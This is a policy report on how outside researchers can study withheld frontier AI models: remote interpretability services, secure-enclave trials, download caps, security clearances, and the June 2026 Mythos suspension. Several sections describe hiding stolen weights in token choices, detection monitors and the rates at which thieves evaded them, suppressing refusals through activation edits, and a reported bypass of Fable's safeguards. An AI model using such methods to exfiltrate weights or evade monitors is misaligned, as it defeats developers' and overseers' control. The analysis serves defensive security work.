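1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that name the prompt, the three neurons, their new value and the output to save. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records the operations as an "intervention graph", a list of extra calculations and the points where they attach to the model.
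2. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes it to machines that already have the model loaded. For the largest models, each machine gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The machines run the model on the prompt. When they reach layer 16, they set the three neurons to 10 and continue the computation with the changed numbers.
5. NDIF returns the values that the researcher marked with the command *save*, here the model's scores for the next token. All the other intermediate numbers stay on the server.

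Doing the analysis on the servers that run the model also saves time. Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends activations to the researcher's computer and waits for the altered values to come back. NDIF was much faster in experiments that alter activations because it transmitted only the final measurements.

### What a closed model would need

NDIF serves only open-weight models. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

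Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer the same interface to closed models. By 2021 Anthropic already had a similar internal tool, Garçon, that let its staff inspect and alter models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code that a researcher attaches, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. An intervention graph is a list of known operations, so many users can share one copy, and a developer's software could check each request before running it.

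On NDIF, the researcher decides what leaves the server and may even work with a copy of the model's parameters, which is harmless because the weights are public. The developer of a withheld model would have to take over that decision, blocking requests that save weights and limiting the rest.

Withholding the weights does not prevent misuse. A user who can alter a model's activations can also suppress its refusals, so a developer should vet users of such a service as strictly as those who get access to a model without safeguards.

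David Bau, who leads NDIF, proposed in the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) that some hosts could be neutral third parties. A neutral host would keep the developer from watching or obstructing the research. But it would also need a copy of the weights, which would give thieves one more place to attack.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave addresses part of this problem by protecting data from the people who run the computer. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read whatever is in memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, and no software can read that key.

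This isolation would be of little use if the enclave could run the wrong program undetected, so the processor provides proof of which code is running, called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hashes with a secret key built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. Before sending anything, each party compares the hashes with those of the code it has approved. Attestation does not show that the approved code is safe, so a flaw in that code could still leak data.

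#### The trial with AISI and Anthropic

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential tests. The enclave was a single Nvidia H100 processor on Microsoft's cloud.

AISI and Anthropic each supplied a fake version of their asset first, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. They then reviewed the code and the rules about who would receive the results, and both had to approve before the enclave ran the test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results accounted for 1 minute and 11 seconds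 of that time.

The trial showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and run it without exchanging their files. The material it protected was not secret, however, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a company would want to hide. A model with a trillion weights would be more than 600 times larger than even the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion. It would need many processors working together, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about its design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that the method still needed significant efficiency improvements before it could work for frontier models.

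#### The Gemini trial

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google already sold. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the central milestone was protecting both sides' actual assets, which the 2024 trial had not done.

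Secret prompts make a test harder to game, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that rewriting all of Google's code for running the model in inspectable form was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could check. Google's cloud also hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was helping to certify that it couldn't see the prompts.

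The trial again used one H100, which has 80 GB of memory. A model with 1 TB of weights would need at least 13 H100s, not counting memory for activations. Trask and colleagues name linked groups of enclaves as the next step.

Both trials ran prompts and collected answers, which is query access with better secrecy. Neither gave the evaluators access to a closed model's internals. An enclave could also run approved code that reads activations, and the OpenMined team has suggested adding NNsight so that a researcher could do this without learning the model's architecture.

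If an evaluator's prompts are hidden from the developer, the developer can no longer monitor the account for misuse. This matters little if the enclave runs a fixed benchmark that both sides have approved, but it would matter much more if an evaluator could send any prompt to a Mythos model without safeguards.

### Working in the developer's offices

The low-technology option is to have the researcher work inside the company that holds the model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its staff member David Rein had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems and information he needed, and its staff answered his questions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes him as "embedded" in the company.

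On-site work needs no new interface, because visitors can use the same tools as the developer's researchers. Visitors also have a colleague who can explain why a result looks strange, which no enclave can provide. Trask and colleagues note that evaluators who get weights tend to have deep ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

The developer can lend a visitor a managed computer and end all access on the last day. During the visit, however, the visitor is an insider who will hear colleagues discuss training methods and remember what they said, even if network controls prevent anyone from copying out a terabyte of data. The developer also chooses whom to invite and what to show them, and a visitor who hopes to return may hesitate to publish a harsh report.

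On-site work is also hard to expand. One desk could accommodate about 17 three-week visits a year, while a remote service can handle many users at once. On-site work therefore suits a brief final check better than a long project.

### How much could leave with the results

When the weights stay on the developer's machines, what leaves is mainly results, and their size limits how much data a thief could smuggle out in them. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. If a server can send out only 10 GB, even an attacker with full control of it can't steal more than 10 GB through that connection.

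A model with one trillion weights of one byte each would take up 1 TB. A research service that returned ten million tokens of text a day, at about 2 bytes each, would send out 20 MB a day. At that rate, sending out a full copy of the weights would take 50,000 days, or about 137 years.

Activations are much bulkier. If one layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the same ten million tokens make about 330 GB a day, so the channel could carry 1 TB in three days. With a hundred such layers, 1 TB would take about 44 minutes.

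These figures measure how much data the channel can carry. An ordinary user could not use that capacity to steal the weights, because the server returns only the text or activations the user requests. To send the weights through the channel, a thief would have to control the server or find an interface that let users save the weights.

Activations can still reveal weights. Many steps in a model, including the last layer, multiply a list of activations by a table of weights. Someone who knows the lists before and after such a step for enough different tokens can solve for the table. A table with 16,384 rows and columns requires activations from at least 16,384 tokens, or about 1.1 GB of data. A developer that offers full internal access therefore needs to limit downloads as well as ban saving weights.

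#### What caps and summaries restore

A thief might not need to copy out the whole terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that weights can be compressed 10 to 100 times more than in standard practice if the thief uses further training to repair the damage from compression. The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which a usable copy fits into 10 GB.

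| What leaves the server | Amount per day | Time to carry 1 TB | Time to carry 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million tokens of text | 20 MB | 50,000 days | 500 days |
| One layer's activations for those tokens | 330 GB | 3 days | 44 minutes |
| Activations with a 100 MB cap | 100 MB | 10,000 days | 100 days |
| One trained probe and one score per answer | 73 KB | 14 million days | 140,000 days |

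The last row assumes the researcher trains a probe on the server. The probe has one two-byte number for each of the layer's 16,384 activations and gives a two-byte score to each of 20,000 answers of 500 tokens. The researcher learns which answers the probe flags, and the server sends out about four million times less data than it would by returning the activations.

Summaries work well when the researcher already knows what to measure. Someone who is still exploring may need the raw activations, and a 100 MB cap allows those from one layer for only about 3,000 tokens a day. Larger products of the research would have to stay on the server. For example, a sparse autoencoder that sorts this layer's activations into 65,536 features would contain about 2.1 billion numbers, or 4.3 GB.

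The cap has to limit total downloads across the whole service. If 50 groups could each download 100 MB a day, a thief who controlled the server and could use all their connections could take a 10 GB copy of the weights in two days.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* notes that commercial services cannot set such low caps because they have to send customers their answers. Text compresses better than weights, so a company that compresses its outgoing text can lower the cap and still serve every customer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) goes further with a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. A research server with no other customers could use a strict cap without either method.

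No cap of this kind prevents distillation. Ten million tokens is enough for 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, about as many as the Shanghai project used.

#### Reviewing results

Reviewers catch what a byte limit lets through, such as a small file containing a table of weights. In the OpenMined trial, people reviewed the code before it ran, and agreement and approval took nearly 27 of the 28 minutes. Interpretability research often consists of many small experiments, each suggested by the one before. At that rate, 20 experiments would require about nine hours of approval, so a researcher could easily spend more time waiting than working.

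A developer could let software approve routine requests, such as a probe score or the effect of changing one neuron, and send only unusual ones to a person. The intervention graph makes this fairly practical because it lists in advance which values the researcher will receive. The reviewer should check only for weights and trade secrets. A reviewer who could also withhold embarrassing results would have the same power over the findings that OpenAI's lawyers had over METR's report.

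### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who has taken over a server could hide the weights in the model's normal-looking answers. At many points in a sentence, several next words are plausible, and the thief can make the choice between them stand for a 0 or a 1. An accomplice outside sends harmless questions and decodes the weights from the answers. This attack requires a compromised server, because a researcher with an ordinary account cannot control how the server selects each word.

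Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose detecting exfiltration by repeating the model's computation. A model chooses its tokens (words or parts of words) partly at random, and the software generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. Given the same prompt, seed and weights, a trusted machine should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The developer therefore logs every answer, reruns a random sample on a separate server and looks for tokens the model should not have produced.

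The match is never perfect, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A careful thief can hide stolen data only in those differences. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method left less than 0.5% of the channel usable. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compression would undo much of this gain, since a copy 100 times smaller could be stolen in about two days.

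#### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine small signs of exfiltration from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) addressed this in October in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Between 41% and 87% of innocent answers contained at least one mismatched token, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would be useless. Their monitor counts a mismatch more heavily when the choice between tokens was not close, because rounding rarely explains such mismatches.

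The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often an honest server's answers contain one, and *λ* is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers. If the server is honest, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each of which defines a suspicious mismatch differently. Allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate *q*, so a research service with unusual prompts would need its own calibration.

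In tests on four open models, the monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seed could stick to close choices, which made them harder to catch. The monitor caught one sending 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but missed one sending 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B for all 250 answers.

At 0.030 bits per token, a research service producing ten million tokens a day would leak about 38 KB daily, and leaking 1 TB would take about 70,000 years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still get out. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, and a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights could open it with that key.

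Both studies tested text, and activations would be harder to check in this way. If rounding differences make the last bit of each number unpredictable, a compromised server could hide one bit in every number it returns. For the layer in the earlier example, that is about 20 GB a day, or 1 TB in 49 days. The developer can remove most of this capacity for hidden data by rounding the numbers before sending them, or by returning the probe's scores instead of the activations.

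## Security clearances as a way to choose outside researchers

Enclaves and download caps limit what users of a withheld model can take away. Governments protect their secrets mainly by choosing who sees them. In the United States, a security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. People with clearances have tested AI models since at least 2024, and a developer could also require outside researchers to have clearances.

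### Tests by people with clearances

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company could not have done this work alone, because judging whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires largely classified knowledge.

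After a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier. NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they checked the classifier on hundreds of invented conversations.

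The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, a far higher share than in normal traffic. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. It also caught Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running.

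In this arrangement, the people who knew the secrets needed clearances, but the engineers who built the filter could work from the list without them. A few cleared experts can therefore help a much larger group of uncleared researchers if the experts write down what they can share.

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, covers more kinds of risk. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies take part through TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI convenes. TRAINS has more than 10 member agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

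#### Mythos on classified systems

In June 2026, an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test through Project Glasswing, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours.

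The official was more careful and said that finding a flaw within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody has claimed a real compromise. The official's version seems safer because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, but it also depends on a single unnamed person.

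The public still does not know how many systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, or whether an older model would have found them too. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Only cleared staff could have run the test, and it was probably very useful to the people who defend those systems, but it gave outside safety researchers almost no information they could use.

### How a US clearance works

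Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FAQs*, a company first decides that an employee needs classified information for a government contract. Government agencies sponsor their own staff. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and usually gives fingerprints.

Investigators search the records of police, courts, employers, schools and creditors. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, they may also talk to the applicant's friends, neighbours, landlords and co-workers. An applicant who lies on the form risks prosecution.

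An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines in a government directive, *SEAD 4*. The directive applies to contractors, grantees and consultants as well as government employees. The guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, finances, personal conduct, alcohol and past handling of protected information. No single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant, but adjudicators resolve any doubt in favour of national security, as RAND explains in a summary of the guidelines.

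After approval, the person enters continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to new problems. This has largely replaced reinvestigating people every few years.

A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to any particular one. Under the federal rule for contractors, published on eCFR, an employee also needs a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning the job requires that specific information.

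The employer also needs approval, usually called a facility clearance. A company cannot request its own and must be sponsored by an agency or an already cleared contractor, according to the jobs-site guide *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, from the same site, says DCSA gives no timeline for this step. Officials also look for foreign ownership or influence, which could complicate approval for a non-profit with a foreign parent.

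#### Why a developer cannot simply order clearances

A contractor may request a clearance only for someone who needs classified information to carry out a classified contract, and may not build up a "cache" of cleared employees in case they become useful. Claude Mythos is a commercial product, and using it to study deception involves no government secrets. A developer therefore could not normally have researchers cleared just to use its model, though it could choose researchers who already have clearances.

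The contractor can also request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. An outside safety researcher would need a sponsor, either a government agency or a cleared company such as the developer, and both may have a stake in what the researcher finds. If the developer hired the researcher as a consultant, the researcher would count as the developer's employee for security purposes under the rule and, apart from authorized visits, could access classified material only on the developer's premises. This dependence on the developer would make it harder for the researcher to criticize it.

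#### Citizenship

Non-citizens do not qualify for a US clearance, however long they have lived in the country. The main exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which the government grants in rare cases where a non-citizen has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. The authorization covers information no higher than Secret and ends with the project, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. Applicants still go through the investigation normally used for Top Secret clearances.

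The authorization never covers intelligence or Restricted Data, the legal term for nuclear weapons information, so a non-citizen could not do NNSA work that depends on nuclear secrets. These rules apply to classified information, but in June 2026 the US government also temporarily barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 itself.

#### Processing times

The latest averages for employees of defence contractors come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site.

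| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision by an adjudicator | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If a researcher's Top Secret clearance case had started on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and had taken the average time, it would have ended on 6 December. By then Anthropic had released three newer versions of Mythos.

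Official figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for the investigation stage of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, but counts only the fastest 90%. If both figures described the same applicants, the slowest tenth of investigations would average about 430 days. This is only a rough estimate because the figures cover somewhat different groups. A researcher who has relatives abroad and spent years studying there is more likely than most to be in the slow group. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has also found inaccuracies in the official timing statistics.

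Temporary eligibility can shorten the wait by letting a citizen with no adverse information start before the investigation ends. Someone who already has a clearance can change jobs much faster. The council reported that transfers within the defence department took up to two days.

#### The British levels

The nearest British equivalents are Security Check (SC), for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to Top Secret. SC relies mainly on criminal, credit and security service records. DV adds a detailed interview about the applicant's private life and a closer look at their finances. An employer has to sponsor the applicant for either one.

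Britain normally requires about five years of residence for SC and ten for DV, and reserves only some posts for its own citizens. A Canadian researcher who had worked in London for six years could therefore qualify for SC, but the same researcher could not get a US Secret clearance after six years in San Francisco. The British rule is much more practical for a government institute that recruits internationally.

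### What the investigation tests

Clearances mainly guard against people whom a foreign state has recruited or could pressure. A spy service can exploit debts, secret relationships and hidden foreign contacts. A developer's identity check would miss most of these problems, because a recruited researcher can have a real passport, a real job and a good publication record.

The guidelines consider a person's record of handling protected information and using computer systems, but someone with a clean record may know nothing about running an AI agent safely. Even AISI, which has its own security team, ran a test in July in which agents attacked third parties. Adjudicators do not examine the test environment, and the investigation does not assess research skill or whether the researcher would publish something that embarrassed the developer.

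*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside evaluation, including accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work ends. An honest, loyal person can cause any of these. The controls the paper draws on, such as giving users only the permissions they need and setting an end date for access, work whether or not the user has a clearance.

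#### Snowden and Teixeira

Two well-known leakers had Top Secret clearances. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, copied a huge number of classified files and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. He said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023, largely to impress online friends.

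Snowden had a political objection that grew while he was doing the job, and Teixeira wanted attention. Neither fits the profile of an agent in debt to a foreign power. The contractor's employee who helped a Discord group use Mythos Preview in April seems closer to Teixeira than to a spy. Background investigations look at a person's past and are not very good at predicting whether that person will want to show friends something exciting.

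Both men also had access to far more than their work required. Teixeira maintained computer systems and had no need to read intelligence reports on the war in Ukraine. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at such material and had not properly reported it. Reviewing access logs and limiting his permissions to what his job required would have protected the material better than a deeper investigation of his life.

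Such leaks are rare, though. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 industry employees are in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of those enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.9 million people. Even if 40 of them leaked deliberately every year, the yearly chance per person would be only about 0.001%. It is hard to say how much of this low rate is due to vetting, because most people would not leak anyway, and the count leaves out undetected spies.

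#### The effect on the overall risk

In the earlier example, 200 accounts, each with a 0.1% yearly risk of compromise, together had about an 18% chance of at least one compromise in a year. Suppose a fifth of each account's risk comes from willing insiders. Clearances that halved the insider risk would lower the overall chance to 16.5%, while better login security that halved the other risks would lower it to about 11%.

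The split is invented, and a state's agent could do much more damage than a thief who found a password. But if most compromises come from weak logins and poorly separated systems, a developer should fix those before it asks anyone for a clearance.

### What safety research would lose

A citizenship requirement would exclude much of the field. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 and found that 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many who earned their first degree abroad have since become citizens, so these figures overstate how many researchers the requirement would exclude. It would probably exclude a larger share of younger researchers, since National Science Foundation surveys show that roughly three in five new US doctorates in computer science in recent years have gone to people on temporary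 visas.

A citizenship requirement for clearances excludes a larger share of teams than of individuals. If 60% of the safety researchers in the United States were citizens, a team of four picked without regard to nationality would be all citizens only about 13% of the time. AISI's auditing game for hidden abilities used teams of about this size. A mixed team could split the work, but its cleared members could not show the others any classified results.

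The delay would also rule out most testing before release, because outside evaluators sometimes get only a week with a model. Researchers would have to be cleared long before anyone knew which model needed testing, which is hard to arrange when the rule forbids keeping a reserve of cleared staff. Even government agencies struggle with the wait. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

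#### Review before publication

People with security clearances promise never to reveal classified information without permission, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit relevant writing for review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a duty by letting the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified.

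A safety researcher who used a clearance only to gain access to a model might never see classified information. But if a test used classified data or ran on a classified system, officials would have a say in what could be published. Researchers would find it hard to know in advance whether they could publish their results, and young academics need publications to build a career.

Recent US policy has moved further towards secrecy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

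At about the same time, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, although it was expected to keep evaluating models internally, Gizmodo reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Representative Khanna, a Democrat, raised the matter with the Commerce Department in August (Khanna, 2026). The administration later declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

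A Semafor column defends some of this secrecy, arguing that knowledge of offensive cyber abilities can be strategically valuable and is better kept private. That argument is reasonable for a working exploit or a flaw in a classified network, but much less convincing for a finding that a model deceives its testers. Other developers need to know about such a finding because their own models may do the same.

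The order to CAISI was a policy decision unrelated to anyone's clearance, but it shows how easily a government can close a channel it controls. Researchers who had gained access through such a channel would have little power to object.

### The case in favour

Government investigators can check criminal and intelligence records that a company cannot see, and they can keep checking after the person has started work. If a foreign state tries to place someone among a developer's outside researchers, only the government has a good chance of noticing.

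Legal penalties are another advantage of clearances, but the secrecy laws protect government information, and a withheld commercial model does not fall under them just because its user has a clearance. Each count of unlawfully disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison, and Teixeira was sentenced to 15 years. Breaching a company's terms of use usually leads to the loss of an account. Someone who shared a Mythos login would face the ordinary laws on computer misuse and trade secrets, with or without a clearance.

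Cleared researchers can also discuss details with government experts. An official can tell them which attack methods foreign states use, or why a chemistry answer that looks harmless is dangerous. The researchers can compare classified test results with their own and help decide what to release, as NNSA did with its list. Researchers at the national laboratories already have clearances and technical training, so a developer could admit some of them quickly.

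These benefits are largest for research on nuclear weapons and on attacks on government systems, where the work itself involves secrets. They are small for research on deception, monitoring or a model's internals, where requiring a clearance would keep out many of the best researchers and add little protection beyond what the developer could get from managed computers and good logs.

### Lighter kinds of vetting

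Companies can check identity and competence themselves, as Anthropic does in its verification programme for cybersecurity work. These checks take only days or weeks and work across borders. But the company chooses who may study its product, and a determined intelligence service can supply an agent with genuine credentials.

A university or research institute can instead sponsor its staff. It would confirm who they are and what they are working on, provide secure computers, and report anyone who leaves. Sponsorship means little unless the institution risks something, such as losing access for all its researchers if it hides a breach. It also leaves out independent researchers, unless an institute agrees to host them.

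The US Census Bureau combines sponsorship with legal penalties. Academics who want to study confidential records on people and businesses propose a project, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath. Breaking the oath can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Non-citizens can apply if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Researchers work in secure facilities, many of them at universities, and staff check that results do not identify anyone before the results leave. A similar law protecting withheld models would give developers the deterrent of a security clearance without requiring researchers to be citizens.

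Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can grant someone the status of "vetted researcher" and require a very large online platform or search engine to give them internal data. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data for research on certain risks to society and promise to publish their results free of charge.

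| Type of vetting | Who decides | Non-citizens | Main checks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Government | Rarely, and only up to Secret | Loyalty, foreign ties, money, conduct | Officials can remove classified material |
| Company verification | Developer | Up to the company | Identity, competence, intended use | Depends on the contract |
| Census Bureau status | Government agency | Yes, after three years' residence | Background, project | Staff check for confidential data |
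| EU vetted researcher | National regulator | Yes | Affiliation, independence, data security | Researcher must publish |

Article 40 requires researchers to be independent and to commit to publishing, neither of which a clearance requires. It also takes the final decision away from the company. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data.

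Article 40 was written for data, and a model creates different risks. A researcher who leaks a platform's records harms the people in them, while one who misuses a model without safeguards can attack people who have nothing to do with the study. A regulator that adapted the scheme to models would need technical staff to inspect test environments and monitoring. It would also need background checks on researchers in the few projects that involve dangerous abilities, because a spy at a respected university could meet every condition in Article 40.

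## The June 2026 suspension of Mythos 5 and access for allied governments

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order made no exception for allied governments, although Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

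### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it would need a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. In the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers foreign companies, governments and government agencies.

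Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at length. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) was the first to report that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies.

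Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over foreign access to Mythos.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Organizations that Anthropic had selected, some of them foreign | The public |
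| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | More than 100 listed US organizations | No customers |
| From 1 July | US organizations, with foreign access under negotiation | The public |

Under the second letter, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. In the last days of June, a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while a British government tester could not.

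OpenAI limited access to its own new model, GPT-5.6, on the day of the second letter. The White House had asked it to offer the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI gave officials the names of its first users and called the limit a short-term step. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", though he thought the government was doing a good job overall.

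### The reason for the order

The first letter did not explain the security concern, but officials told Anthropic verbally that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later traced this to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the report was. Anthropic wrote that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. According to Axios, the administration held that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had not responded seriously. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*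 (2026), a Reuters report, describes a wider fear that military intelligence services in China or Russia would misuse such models.

A flaw in Fable's filters does not by itself explain the ban on Mythos, which lacks some of those filters. The main safeguard for Mythos is choosing who can use it. That may be why Mythos, the less restricted model, came back first. The government could approve a list of Mythos users whether or not anyone had fixed Fable's filters, but it could not approve everyone who might buy Fable.

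Only some of what Anthropic did to satisfy the government is known. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which covers a later dispute, summarizes the settlement as tighter safeguards and more early access for the US government.

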